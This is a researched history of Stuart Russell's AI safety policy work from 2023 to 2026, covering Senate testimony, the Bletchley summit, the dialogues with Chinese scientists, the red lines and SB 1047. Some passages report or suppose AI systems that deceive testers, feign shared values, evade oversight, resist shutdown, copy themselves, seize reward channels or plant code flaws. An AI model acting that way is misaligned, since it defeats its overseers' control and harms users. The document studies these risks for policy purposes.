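# Stuart Russell's international AI safety diplomacy and policy work, 2023 to 2025

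## Russell's case for regulation and the Bletchley Park summit, 2023

Stuart Russell (born 1962) is a British computer scientist and a professor at the University of California, Berkeley. With Peter Norvig he wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the standard AI textbook, used by more than 1,500 universities. In 2016 he founded Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), and in 2019 he published *Human Compatible*, a book about what he calls the control problem, the question of how humans can permanently keep power over machines more capable than they are. From 2023 to 2025 he raised this problem with governments. He testified to the US Senate, helped convene Chinese and Western scientists, and argued that developers of advanced AI should have to show that a system is safe before they release it.

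The timing owed much to OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and the more capable GPT-4 in March 2023. Hundreds of millions of people tried a chatbot, and Russell told the World Economic Forum's podcast in 2023 that this gave them a taste of what real AI would be like. On 22 March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asking governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not. More than 31,000 people signed, and the institute put Russell near the top of its list of prominent signatories. He told the podcast that he did not want to ban AI research, but that governments move slowly and a pause would let regulation catch up with the fast-moving technology.

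In May he also signed a one-sentence statement from the non-profit Center for AI Safety that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

### The argument to the Senate

On 25 July 2023 Russell testified before a Senate subcommittee on technology and the law. His written testimony, which CHAI published as *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (2023), defines a machine as intelligent to the extent that its actions can be expected to achieve its objectives. People supply those objectives. In chess, for example, a programmer defines checkmate and the program looks for a way to reach it. Russell calls this the standard model of AI. Its weakness is that people may state the objective wrongly, which he calls the King Midas problem, after the king who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold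 and got exactly that. The mistake becomes worse as machines become more capable, because a capable machine can also prevent human interference, acquire resources and deceive people about its intentions to achieve its objective.

Russell's example was the social media feed. Companies train recommender systems to maximise clicks or time on the platform, and he argued that the systems can do this by nudging users towards tastes that are easier to predict, which are probably more extreme. He relied on this claim more than the evidence justified. He cited theory and simulations, including a paper of his own, and acknowledged that the companies' secrecy prevented the large experiments that would test the idea. Later in the same testimony, he said without qualification that the algorithms learn to manipulate humans and polarise societies.

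Large language models such as ChatGPT fit the standard model badly, and Russell thought this made them worse. Developers train them to imitate human writing rather than giving them an explicit objective, such as winning at chess. People write with goals in mind, such as winning an election or persuading someone to marry them, and a model that imitates them well may acquire those goals too. Russell pointed to Sydney, a version of GPT-4 in Microsoft's Bing search engine, which spent pages urging the journalist Kevin Roose to leave his wife and kept returning to the subject when Roose tried to talk about garden rakes. He granted on the podcast that other explanations were possible, but this barely weakens his main point, which was that no one could tell from a model's billions or trillions of adjustable numbers what objectives, if any, it had acquired.

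The danger grows with artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds human ability in every relevant respect. Russell doubted that enlarging the models of 2023 would be enough. Researchers still needed, among other things, a design with a consistent internal model of the world and a way for systems to plan over long periods. He would not predict when they would find these, but he warned against assuming that they wouldn't. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, dismissed atomic power as "moonshine"; the next morning Leo Szilard read about the speech and conceived the nuclear chain reaction on a walk. There was also a strong financial incentive to build AGI. Russell put its value at about 14 quadrillion dollars, far more than existing investment.

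Russell concluded that further development towards AGI, with current levels of safety and understanding, was likely to lead to "unacceptable risk". He gave no probability of catastrophe. His conclusion seems to rest on how large and permanent the loss would be, and on not knowing how likely it is. Someone who expects advanced systems to be easy to correct could therefore accept most of the earlier steps and still reject the conclusion. Russell replied on the podcast that "once you lose control, you don't get it back."

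Russell then set out what he wanted governments to do:

- License AI providers and register systems, hardware and possibly large training runs. American restaurants need about ten permits to open, he noted, and some 50,000 open every year anyway.
- Give outside researchers access to systems that interact with large numbers of citizens, and settle precise definitions of fairness for algorithms.
- Enforce labels on machine-generated content, and guarantee people the right to know whether they are dealing with a machine.
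- Ban algorithms that can decide to kill human beings.
- Set basic safety requirements, remove systems that violate them from the market, and oblige providers to build in a way of shutting down a system and all its copies.
- Create a federal agency with the power to make rules, because statutes go out of date too quickly. The European Union had already had to add a whole section on language models to its draft AI Act.
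- Set up an international coordinating body, and perhaps a research organisation comparable to CERN, the European particle physics laboratory.

Someone determined to break the law could ignore all of this, and Russell considered it essentially impossible to police the spread of software. Advanced chips are easier to control because very few companies can make them, in factories that cost tens of billions of dollars. He suggested that chips should run only programs that have an authorised signature or, better, a mathematical proof of their own safety that the hardware can check. Computer scientists have built this "proof-carrying code" for conventional programs, but in 2023 nobody could write such a proof for a large language model. The same limitation affects the principle on which most of his other proposals depend.

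### The burden of proof

By December 2023 Russell had reduced his message to that principle. In *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023), prepared for a Senate forum on AI risk, he wrote that developers should have to rigorously demonstrate a system's safety to regulators before they may release it. Without such a rule, a regulator or an injured person has to show that a product is dangerous. Russell wanted regulation that applies before release (ex ante) because penalties after harm or a violation (ex post) come too late for some harms. On the podcast, he compared it to speed limits, under which police fine speeding drivers without waiting for them to kill somebody.

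Russell argued that nuclear power, aviation and medicines are already regulated this way. He said the same of sandwiches, which food safety experts had assured him are subject to far more rules than AI. A nuclear operator who complained that it was difficult to stop the plant exploding would get no sympathy, he said, and if AI developers could not meet the safety criteria, "so be it". That autumn he said more bluntly that such developers "cannot build or deploy their systems. Full stop." *On the UK Summit*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reproduced the remark.

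Much of the case against the comparison with aviation comes from Russell's own testimony. For most of its history, he wrote, AI resembled aeronautics because engineers assembled systems from parts they understood and could usually predict what a change would do. An aircraft maker can calculate the load on a wing, bend a real wing until it breaks, and combine the known failure rates of components into an estimate for the whole aircraft. A neural network is produced by quintillions of small random adjustments, and no comparable theory tells an engineer how it will respond to an untried input. Russell's group found that an average human player could beat Go programs rated more than 1,000 points above the best human by playing in an unusual but legal style. Other researchers proved that whoever trains a network for a customer can plant a backdoor that the customer cannot detect.

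Medicines are perhaps the closer parallel. Regulators approve some drugs based on clinical trials even though nobody fully understands how the drugs work, so meeting a burden of proof doesn't strictly require explaining the mechanism. But a trial is informative because the drug will act in later patients roughly as it did in the trial. An AI system that can deceive people about its intentions might behave well during testing and differently afterwards.

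The comparison therefore supports Russell on who should carry the burden, but leaves it unclear whether anyone could have met it. Russell largely conceded the second point. He told the Senate that nobody could write a criterion that excluded only the dangerous systems, and that there was no approved template for a safe AI system, as there is for a reactor. He called the main existing safety technique, in which people rate a model's answers and training favours the better ones, "highly porous". Read literally, his rule would have kept the most capable models off the market until the science improved, and he expected it to push developers into doing that science. In December he accepted that "safe" was still too vague a requirement and asked, as a minimum, for proof that systems would not do certain plainly unacceptable things. He developed this idea into behavioural red lines.

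Russell later put numbers on what developers would have to prove. According to the columnist Tanit Koch, he argues that people accept a one-in-a-million annual risk of a nuclear meltdown and might accept a one-in-100-million risk of extinction from AI, while some chief executives in the industry acknowledge a risk closer to one in ten. That is about ten million times the risk people might accept. Engineers can estimate the risk of a meltdown from what they know about the plant, but no one has an equivalent method for loss of control over an AI system, so developers have no way to prove that they meet such a threshold.

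Opponents in 2023 more often attacked regulation itself. On the World Economic Forum podcast, Russell disputed the claim that regulation kills innovation. He said the Chernobyl disaster had cut the number of new nuclear plants about tenfold, though he gave no source, and argued that an industry that escapes regulation may destroy itself. He also rejected the argument that China would go ahead regardless, saying it had already announced stricter rules than anything the United States was likely to pass. The AI researcher Yann LeCun had just called people like Russell prophets of doom. "We're not predicting doom," Russell said. "We're saying we need to work on containment."

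### The summit at Bletchley Park

In July 2023, Russell urged governments to outline an agreement and a body to coordinate it before the international meeting on AI that Rishi Sunak, then British prime minister, was planning for the end of the year. In September, Russell told a London audience that officials were "running around like headless chickens", Fortune (2023) reported. The AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November, had more modest aims than Russell's. The UK Government concentrated on two dangers from frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time: misuse, for example in biological or cyber attacks, and loss of control.

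The UK Government's official guest list, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), includes 27 governments besides the host, among them the United States and China, along with the main AI companies and 46 universities, research bodies and civil society groups. Berkeley is on the list, but individuals are not named. A week before the summit, CHAI's *AI Safety Summit by UK Government* (2023) announced that Russell would attend. CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) reports that he had also co-convened a meeting of Chinese and Western scientists at Ditchley Park in England that month. *AI Summit Talks featuring Professor Stuart Russell* listed him as a speaker next door to Bletchley Park on the eve of the summit. The main summit discussions were closed to the press, and the official summaries identify only the chairs, so they don't show what Russell said.

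Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration (Perrigo, 2023, *U.K.’s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress*). The signatories recognised short-term and longer-term risks and promised to cooperate on them. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*, they affirmed that developers of unusually powerful systems have "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, and encouraged them to be open about how they measure and monitor dangerous capabilities. Russell wanted developers to be required to satisfy a regulator before releasing a system, but the governments did not try to agree on any enforceable rules.

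His principle had more support in the closed sessions. Angela McLean, the UK government's chief scientific adviser, chaired a roundtable on the role of scientists, and her summary in the UK Government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) is close to his position: "The burden of proof on safety should remain with the vendors of AI". In her summary, scientists would design the tests, and models would have off switches that nobody could remove. Another roundtable, on loss of control, concluded that current models posed no existential risk, that the evidence could not rule one out for future models, and that even a pause in some frontier development might be suitable. Both summaries were notes of conversations, and the UK published them with the caveat that they were not government policy.

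On the second day, ten countries, the European Union and ten companies backed joint testing of the next generation of models, according to the UK Government (2023). China had signed the Declaration but did not attend that day or join the testing agreement, Rappler reported. Sunak did not explain whether governments would receive the models' internal parameters or only be able to query them, Perrigo noted. The Dutch digital minister, Alexandra van Huffelen, compared the companies' own safety policies to "school kids marking their own homework" in Computer Weekly's *AI Safety Summit*.

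### Extinction and present harms

Computer Weekly reported that trade unions and civil society groups called the summit a missed opportunity, partly because it prioritised speculative future risks over existing harms. Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute said in the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts comment on the outcomes* that, after a decade of intensive research on AI ethics, regulation and safety, the summit's results felt like "a step in the wrong direction". Amba Kak, executive director of the AI Now Institute, a research group, told Perrigo that industry had captured the conversation and would end up with regulation that entrenched its own interests, but she welcomed a late shift in the programme towards nearer-term risks.

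Russell was concerned about current harms as well as the risks of AGI. In his July testimony he discussed bias, manipulation, disinformation and job losses before turning to AGI, and he made urgent regulation of current problems the first heading in his programme for government. In December he wrote that he did not mean to imply that existing harms should be neglected. He also described a demonstration of what he considered a present danger, given at Bletchley Park by a member of the UK's new AI Safety Institute. A language model wrote and sent a letter to a fictional Harvard student about problems with registration and fees, with a link to a convincing fake Harvard login page that would capture the student's password.

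This is a good answer to anyone who thinks Russell ignored present harms, because a developer who had to prove safety before release would have to deal with defamation and phishing as well as loss of control. It is a weaker answer to the complaint about attention, since ministers had limited time at a two-day summit and the hosts had chosen to focus on frontier AI. The restaurant comparison also doesn't address Kak's worry, since large companies can generally absorb the cost of licences more easily than small ones.

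### What came of the summit

The summit's most durable results were institutions for gathering evidence. The UK turned its AI taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025, and the United States announced its own institute during the summit. Sunak also asked Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian winner of the Turing Award, to lead a scientific assessment of frontier AI, advised by a panel from the participating countries. Bengio and 95 other experts published the first edition of this assessment, the International AI Safety Report, in January 2025, in time for a summit in Paris, and an update that October. The report gives governments a common account of the risks and of ways to reduce them, but places no obligation on developers.

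Summits followed in Seoul, Paris and Delhi. Around the time of the Delhi summit in 2026, Russell told AFP that governments were letting private companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth", and called this a dereliction of duty.

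## The dialogues with Chinese scientists, 2023 to 2026

On 31 October 2023, the day before the Bletchley Park summit opened, 19 scientists and policy experts published a joint statement calling for enforceable rules of a kind the summit did not address. They had met earlier that month at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, for the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). The computer scientists Russell, Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang convened the meeting. Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, and Zhang, a former president of the Chinese search company Baidu, are both professors at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Further meetings followed in Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London.

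The first meeting took place at Ditchley Park, according to CHAI, which helped to organise it. Some accounts confuse it with the summit, including Gardels's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, which places the meeting at Bletchley Park.

### How the dialogues work

FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, ran the first meeting jointly with CHAI and the Ditchley Foundation, according to its own *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023). The Safe AI Forum, which Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk founded as a project of FAR.AI, has organised the later ones. FAR.AI's page *International Dialogues on AI Safety* says the forum takes no money from corporate AI labs. The participants talk in private, sign a statement, and usually present it to officials or company executives.

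Diplomats call this track II. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the United Nations telecommunications agency ITU, defines it as informal contact between people outside government, who can explore ideas that their governments may be unable or unwilling to discuss in public. The participants cannot, however, commit a government to anything.

Heide co-wrote a guide for organisers of such meetings, *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023), which came out on the same day as the Ditchley statement. The guide explains how talks without authority might still change behaviour. American and Chinese developers could each skip a safety measure because they expect the other to skip it. That expectation becomes harder to hold if experts from both countries say publicly that they are worried.

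The guide also describes how a dialogue can do harm. Participants might pick up technical insights that speed up the race, or come away more excited about powerful AI than worried by it. People at home might accuse them of helping an adversary, and officials might resent them for conducting foreign policy without permission. Guest and colleagues also expected the Chinese participants to have closer ties to their government than the Americans, as Soviet scientists did at the Cold War Pugwash conferences on nuclear weapons. Such ties help a statement reach officials, but they may limit what a Chinese scientist can say, and they make it harder for the others to tell a personal view from an official one.

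### Ditchley Park and the Beijing red lines

The Ditchley signatories believed that AI might threaten humanity's existence "in the coming decades". They wanted governments to monitor large data centres and AI incidents, and to require registration of every model above a certain level of capability, including open-source copies and derivatives. Frontier developers would undergo independent audits of their security and their models' safety, and would tell the authorities how they expected their systems to behave in outside tests and after release. A regulator could then compare the predictions with the results to see how well a developer understood its own system.

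The signatories also wanted governments to define red lines. If a system crossed one, its operators would have to shut it down immediately, along with all its copies. Developers would have to convince regulators before release that a system would not cross the lines, and for the most advanced models, during training too. This requirement applies Russell's burden of proof and extends it to training, when a dangerous system might already exist inside a laboratory. The signatories did not specify the red lines or explain how to shut down copies of an open model that other people had already downloaded.

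They also called on leading developers to commit at least a third of their AI research and development budgets to safety, and on government agencies to fund academic and non-profit research on AI safety and governance in at least the same proportion. They gave no calculation for the figure, which seems to have been a way of saying that safety deserved a large share.

In March 2024 the group met in Beijing, with the state-funded Beijing Academy of AI as co-host, and said what the red lines should be. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists five, and describes the list as incomplete:

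- No AI system should be able to copy or improve itself unless humans explicitly approve and help. This includes building new systems of similar or greater ability.
- No system should act to increase its own power and influence unduly.
- No system should substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.
- No system should be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
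- No system should be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it could or would cross any of the other four lines.

The line on deception protects the others, because a regulator can learn little from testing a system that can hide what it would do. The lines on copying, cyberattacks and deception are stricter than the line on power, because a system crosses them merely by being able to do these things, whereas it crosses the line on power only by acting. Words such as "unduly", "substantially" and "consistently" leave the exact limits unclear. The signatories knew that the list was not yet a set of tests, and asked for methods of measurement to be developed before there was a meaningful risk of a system crossing a line.

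To enforce the lines, each country would register models and training runs above a threshold of computation or capability, and its regulators would align their requirements with those of other countries. Countries would have to pass an international audit of their rules to get access to global markets. Developers would have to show convincingly that their systems would stay within the lines, for example through rigorous experiments, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. The group repeated its demand that developers and governments set aside a third of their research budgets for safety. The market penalty would probably work better against small countries than against the United States and China, which have the largest AI companies and big markets of their own.

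More than half of the Beijing signatories worked in China, including the chief executive of the AI developer Zhipu AI and the head of research at ByteDance, TikTok's parent company. Their support was unusual. IAPS's *Topics for track IIs* notes that senior figures at several American AI companies had repeatedly warned of catastrophic risk, but there were fewer examples from Chinese companies. On the second day the scientists took the list to senior Chinese officials and chief executives. FAR.AI's report of the meeting, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), says the officials "expressed enthusiasm", but doesn't identify them or mention any promise.

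### Venice and the problem of checking

The Venice meeting in September 2024 was about making the red lines enforceable. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) asks states to keep safety research out of their wider competition over AI and proposes work in three areas.

The first is emergency preparedness. National AI safety authorities would meet in an international body and commit to registering models, reporting incidents, and agreeing in advance on tripwires and contingency plans. The group wanted this done regardless of when anyone expected dangerous systems to arrive.

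Regulators would set early-warning thresholds, levels of capability at which a model might be close to a red line. A model below these thresholds would need only limited testing, but the developer of a model above them would have to submit a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The signatories asked for a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community, because they thought testing gave only a coarse understanding of a model. States could require independent experts to approve the safety case before any further training or release. Monitoring would continue after release, and automatic checks would shut a model down if someone ran it outside the conditions assumed in the safety case.

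This scheme is more practical than the one from Beijing, since most models would be exempt from the heaviest requirements. It still depends on a kind of proof that nobody could supply for a large neural network, a difficulty Russell had already conceded to the Senate.

The third area was research on verification, or ways for a government to check what a developer or another government says about safety. Auditors could inspect a company's records, software could log what its engineers did, and mechanisms built into AI chips could help confirm what a state had declared about large training runs. The methods would have to protect commercial and state secrets, or nobody would accept them. This may be the most useful of the Venice proposals, because a red line between rivals is of little use if neither can tell whether the other has crossed it. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* draws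 a similar lesson from an earlier agreement against commercial espionage, which depended on "intent" although neither side trusted the other to judge it.

The final Venice text omits the demand for a third of research budgets and calls instead for funds that would grow to "a significant fraction" of global spending on AI research and development. Gardels, who co-founded the institute that hosted the meeting, printed a version that still contains the third. It may have been an earlier draft, in which case someone objected to the number before the text was final.

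### Shanghai, Singapore and the evidence of deception

In July 2025 the group met in Shanghai to discuss AI systems that deceive people. Earlier statements had treated loss of control mostly as a future danger. The Shanghai signatories, including Russell, wrote that some systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts. A month earlier, in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) had described such evidence from Anthropic and OpenAI, which had reported cases in which models deceived people to reach an objective, pretended to share human values, or evaded oversight. Singer and colleagues judged the evidence for catastrophic risks to be growing but still inconclusive.

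The signatories asked for safety assurance from developers, including monitoring before and after release; global red lines that outsiders can verify, with an international body to coordinate standards; and research into systems that are safe by design. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation whose chief executive signed the statement, acknowledged in its *Special Edition* that much of the statement repeated earlier ones and saw its urgency as the main change. But if a model can deceive its testers, a good test result is weaker evidence of safety, which makes the Venice demand for something better than testing more important.

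Russell also helped plan a conference in Singapore in April 2025, at which more than 100 experts from eleven countries agreed on priorities for technical research. Their report, the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, concentrates on keeping general-purpose AI under human control, as The Decoder's *100 experts call for more research into the control of AI systems* describes. The report does not deal with regulation, which probably made agreement easier, because a government can fund work on oversight without accepting any limit on its companies.

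Singapore held a second exchange in May 2026 and published the result in July. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* updates the list to account for growing misuse and for more capable autonomous agents, which companies were deploying more widely.

### London and the turn to misuse

Misuse was also the subject of the IDAIS meeting at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026, co-hosted by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. The full statement appears in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). Its signatories argued that AI was reducing the skill attackers need and increasing the damage they can do. They said frontier systems could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser, and had overtaken PhD-level experts on some tasks relevant to designing pathogens. They added that biological misuse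 was developing more slowly than cyberattack but could cause mass casualties.

They also forecast that within a year, people outside government with very little capacity of their own would gain "certain state-level cyberattack capabilities", and that some damage was already likely.

The signatories counted lone individuals as well as criminal groups among these attackers, but didn't specify which state-level capabilities they meant. The forecast runs until April 2027, and people may disagree about whether it has come true.

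The London proposals are narrower than the earlier ones and easier to carry out. On cyberattacks, the signatories wanted governments to strengthen critical infrastructure and build their own capacity to test frontier models. Governments and developers would jointly set capability thresholds that trigger testing and, where necessary, a delay before release. This arrangement would rest on a legal compact instead of voluntary promises. Developers would also give trusted defenders early access to new models so they could fix flaws first. Dong writes in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that Anthropic was doing much the same that month with its Mythos model, offering it to selected institutions before the public.

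On biology, they asked developers to filter dangerous material out of training data, especially for open models, because nobody can reverse their release. They also wanted mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and other nucleic acids, and wanted only vetted users to have access to the most dangerous biological capabilities.

The statements have changed considerably since 2023. At Ditchley Park the signatories wanted developers to prove that a system would not cross a red line, and operators to shut down any system that did. In London they said that some frontier systems could already carry out offensive operations that had once taken specialists weeks. That is at least close to the Beijing red line on cyberattacks, which concerns what a system is able to do. Yet they asked for testing, delay and control of access, not for these systems to be shut down. They also no longer asked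 for a fixed share of research spending. Loss of control, the danger that had brought Russell into the project, appears mainly in a closing warning about what may follow.

The group may have chosen this danger because Washington and Beijing could most easily agree on it. Neither government wants terrorists or criminals to have these capabilities, whatever it thinks about slowing down its own companies. The signatories said the United States and China had a particular responsibility for coordination.

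### Influence on governments

Zhang said after the Venice meeting that many governments, "including China", had used the group's statements as a reference when making policies and regulations. FAR.AI published the remark in *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, but Zhang convenes the meetings and named no policy. ITU also wrote that the Ditchley and Beijing statements "have informed" later official negotiations, without giving specifics.

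The better evidence is that three of the leading figures in the China AI Safety and Development Association had signed IDAIS statements: Yao, former vice foreign minister Fu Ying, and Xue Lan, an adviser to China's State Council. The association began work in February 2025 and describes itself as China's counterpart to the British and American safety institutes. Singer and colleagues traced its origins using dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language sources. They concluded that a small group with international connections had carried ideas about AI safety into Chinese policy circles, and that a speech by President Xi Jinping suggested the group might be influencing the leadership.

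This makes it plausible that IDAIS contributed, but does not separate its effect from other influences. Singer and colleagues name the Bletchley summit and the 2023 statement on extinction as examples of the international contact that made AI safety respectable in China. Oliver Guest, one of those colleagues, had also written the guide for organisers with Heide, so he was not a complete outsider. Singer and colleagues also found clear limits to the association's power. The association mainly represents China abroad, does not itself test frontier models, and had not brought about binding safety rules at home. They thought the government backed it largely to gain a place in global discussions.

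Some Chinese texts closely parallel the IDAIS statements. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which co-hosted that month's IDAIS meeting, published a framework with red lines and early-warning indicators for cyberattack, biological and chemical risks, self-replication, deception and other dangers. The framework closely resembles the Beijing list combined with the Venice thresholds. Several of the laboratory's researchers had signed IDAIS statements, and Concordia AI co-authored the framework. But Concordia AI also compared it to safety frameworks adopted by developers elsewhere, and those could equally have been the model. Two experts from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which helps to set Chinese AI standards, signed the Shanghai statement, according to IDAIS's signatory lists.

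General statements by Chinese officials are weaker evidence. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes a Chinese official who wanted mankind to be able to "press the stop button at critical moments", which sounds like the Ditchley demand for shutdown. But China's Global AI Governance Initiative called for more controllable AI in October 2023, before IDAIS had published anything. In July 2026 Xi spoke publicly about loss of control over AI, his first known mention of that risk. DigiChina's *Forum* cautions that Chinese leaders may not mean the same thing by it as AI safety researchers do. The day before Xi spoke, an essay in the party's main theoretical journal used a broader idea of human control that included preserving human judgment.

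Official talks between the United States and China also took up subjects IDAIS had raised. Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that the two governments agreed in May 2026 to start a new round of talks on AI safety. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the aim was to stop powerful models from reaching "non-state actors", the same concern the London signatories had expressed weeks earlier. Lim and Kok (2026) reported in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that in September the two sides discussed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. In Venice, IDAIS had asked for incident reporting among a wider group of states.

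The timing suggests influence but does not prove it. ChinaTalk cites a count by Concordia AI of 12 unofficial AI dialogues between China and the West, and Brookings' *From Geneva* features a participant in one that had run for seven years. Any of these could have conveyed the same ideas, and by 2026 officials could see the cyberattacks themselves.

Gardels compares IDAIS to Pugwash, which he credits with helping to bring about several arms control treaties. But Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that even a dialogue with political backing is hard to turn into a lasting process, because no single American institution clearly controls model testing, release decisions or diplomacy over the models' risks, and China has a similar problem in a different form. Scientists who persuade one ministry may therefore find that another makes the decision.

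When Xi visited Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed on a regular dialogue and a channel for communicating about incidents. Lee (2026) pointed out in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* that neither agreed to slow anything down. China's foreign ministry had just dismissed American calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering".

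## The Science paper and California's SB 1047, 2024

In 2024 Russell also made his case in *Science* and to the California legislature. On 20 May, the day before an AI summit opened in Seoul, the journal published *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, by Bengio and 24 co-authors, including Russell. The others included Yao, Zhang and Xue, whom he knew from the dialogues; Geoffrey Hinton, a Turing Award winner who had worked on AI at Google; and the psychologist and Nobel laureate Daniel Kahneman.

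The authors had released a draft, *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, in October 2023, shortly before the Bletchley Park summit. The final title narrows the subject to extreme risks. By May, governments had held the summit and issued their first guidelines, and the authors judged that these plans "fall critically short".

### The argument of the paper

"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" did not claim to know when AI would outperform people in most important fields, but treated this as a serious possibility within the current decade or the next. Its main concern was autonomous systems, which pursue goals and act in the world. GPT-4 was not autonomous, but people had quickly adapted it to browse the web, design and run chemistry experiments, and operate other software.

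A developer could give such a system a bad goal by accident, through what Russell calls the King Midas problem or because training never covers every situation the system will meet, and a malicious user could do it on purpose. The system might then win people's trust, acquire money, copy itself across servers as computer worms do, or plant security flaws in the code it writes. People would find it difficult to intervene if the system did these things skilfully.

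"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" also describes how people could lose control of AI without the AI plotting to take it. As AI becomes faster and cheaper than human workers, companies and armies that pay people to check its decisions may lose to rivals that don't, so they hand over control voluntarily. This part of the argument relies only on competition, so it should interest readers who doubt Russell's claims about hidden objectives.

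Bigger models and more computing power would not solve these problems, in the authors' view. They named five areas of research that needed breakthroughs:

- Oversight and honesty. More capable systems are better at exploiting weaknesses in testing, for example by producing false but convincing answers.
- Robustness. Systems behave unpredictably in new situations, and some of these failures persist or get worse as models grow.
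- Interpretability. Researchers could test large models only by trial and error, and needed to understand their inner workings.
- Inclusive development. Developers need ways to reduce bias and to take account of the values of the many populations that AI will affect.
- Emerging problems. Future systems might take over the channel that delivers their rewards in training, or exploit weaknesses in shutdown mechanisms. Researchers had seen such failures only in theory or in the laboratory.

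To help governments regulate AI, researchers also needed better tests for dangerous capabilities, tests of whether a system was inclined to use them, methods for assessing risk in society as a whole, and defences against people who misuse AI. Existing tests could sometimes show that a model had a dangerous capability but could not reliably show that it lacked one, so the authors wanted large safety margins.

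The Science paper estimated that only 1 to 3 per cent of AI publications dealt with safety. Like the first IDAIS statement, it called on large companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. The paper described this as comparable to spending on capabilities, although spending only the minimum would leave twice as much for everything else.

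The governance plan starts with expert national institutions that can act quickly. In its press release for the paper, *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks*, the University of Oxford contrasted the US AI Safety Institute's annual budget of $10 million with the Food and Drug Administration's $6.7 billion. Under the plan, regulators would require incident reports, registration of frontier systems and protection for whistleblowers. Outside auditors could examine a model's inner workings, and even retrain it, from the start of development.

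"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" proposed that developers carry the burden of proving their systems safe, the principle Russell had taken to the Senate. Developers would submit safety cases, and governments would set the acceptable level of risk and employ experts to check the cases. The paper argued that people who disagree about the future of AI could still accept this rule, because a developer can easily show that a weak system is safe. Requirements would tighten automatically when AI reached certain capabilities, and relax if progress was slow. For exceptionally capable systems, governments had to be ready to license development, restrict the systems' autonomy in important social roles, and halt development or deployment until adequate protections existed.

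The authors accepted that researchers might not solve the technical problems in time. If that happened, their plan, like Russell's rule, would keep the most capable systems off the market.

In the University of Oxford release, Russell was blunter than the joint text, saying the paper "calls for strict regulation by governments, not voluntary codes of conduct written by industry". The authors eventually wanted such regulation, but they also gave voluntary measures a temporary role. Until regulation was ready, companies were to make "if-then" commitments, naming the safety measures they would take if a model showed a particular dangerous capability. Regulators would draw on the best of these commitments when writing rules for everyone. Russell also repeated his comparison with the rules for sandwiches.

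### What SB 1047 required

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and both houses had passed it by the end of August. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to models trained using more than 10^26 computing operations that cost more than $100 million. It also applied to models made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on additional data) using at least 3 × 10^25 operations that cost more than $10 million. Lennart Heim, a researcher at RAND, told TIME in June that no existing system would qualify.

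Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft and misuse, be able to shut down every copy under its control, write a safety protocol, and publish a redacted version of it. Before release, the developer had to test whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm" and record the tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

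From 2026, an outside auditor would check compliance every year. Developers would also have to report safety incidents to California's Attorney General within 72 hours. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have to identify any customer buying enough computation to train a covered model, and be able to cut off that customer's access.

The bill counted four kinds of critical harm:

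- Mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.
- Mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.
- Casualties or damage on the same scale from a model that acts with little human supervision and does something that would be a serious crime if a person did it.
- Other harms of comparable severity.

The third of these comes closest to Russell's worry about loss of control. The bill did not count harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, nor did it count discrimination or the manipulation of social media users, which Russell had raised in the Senate.

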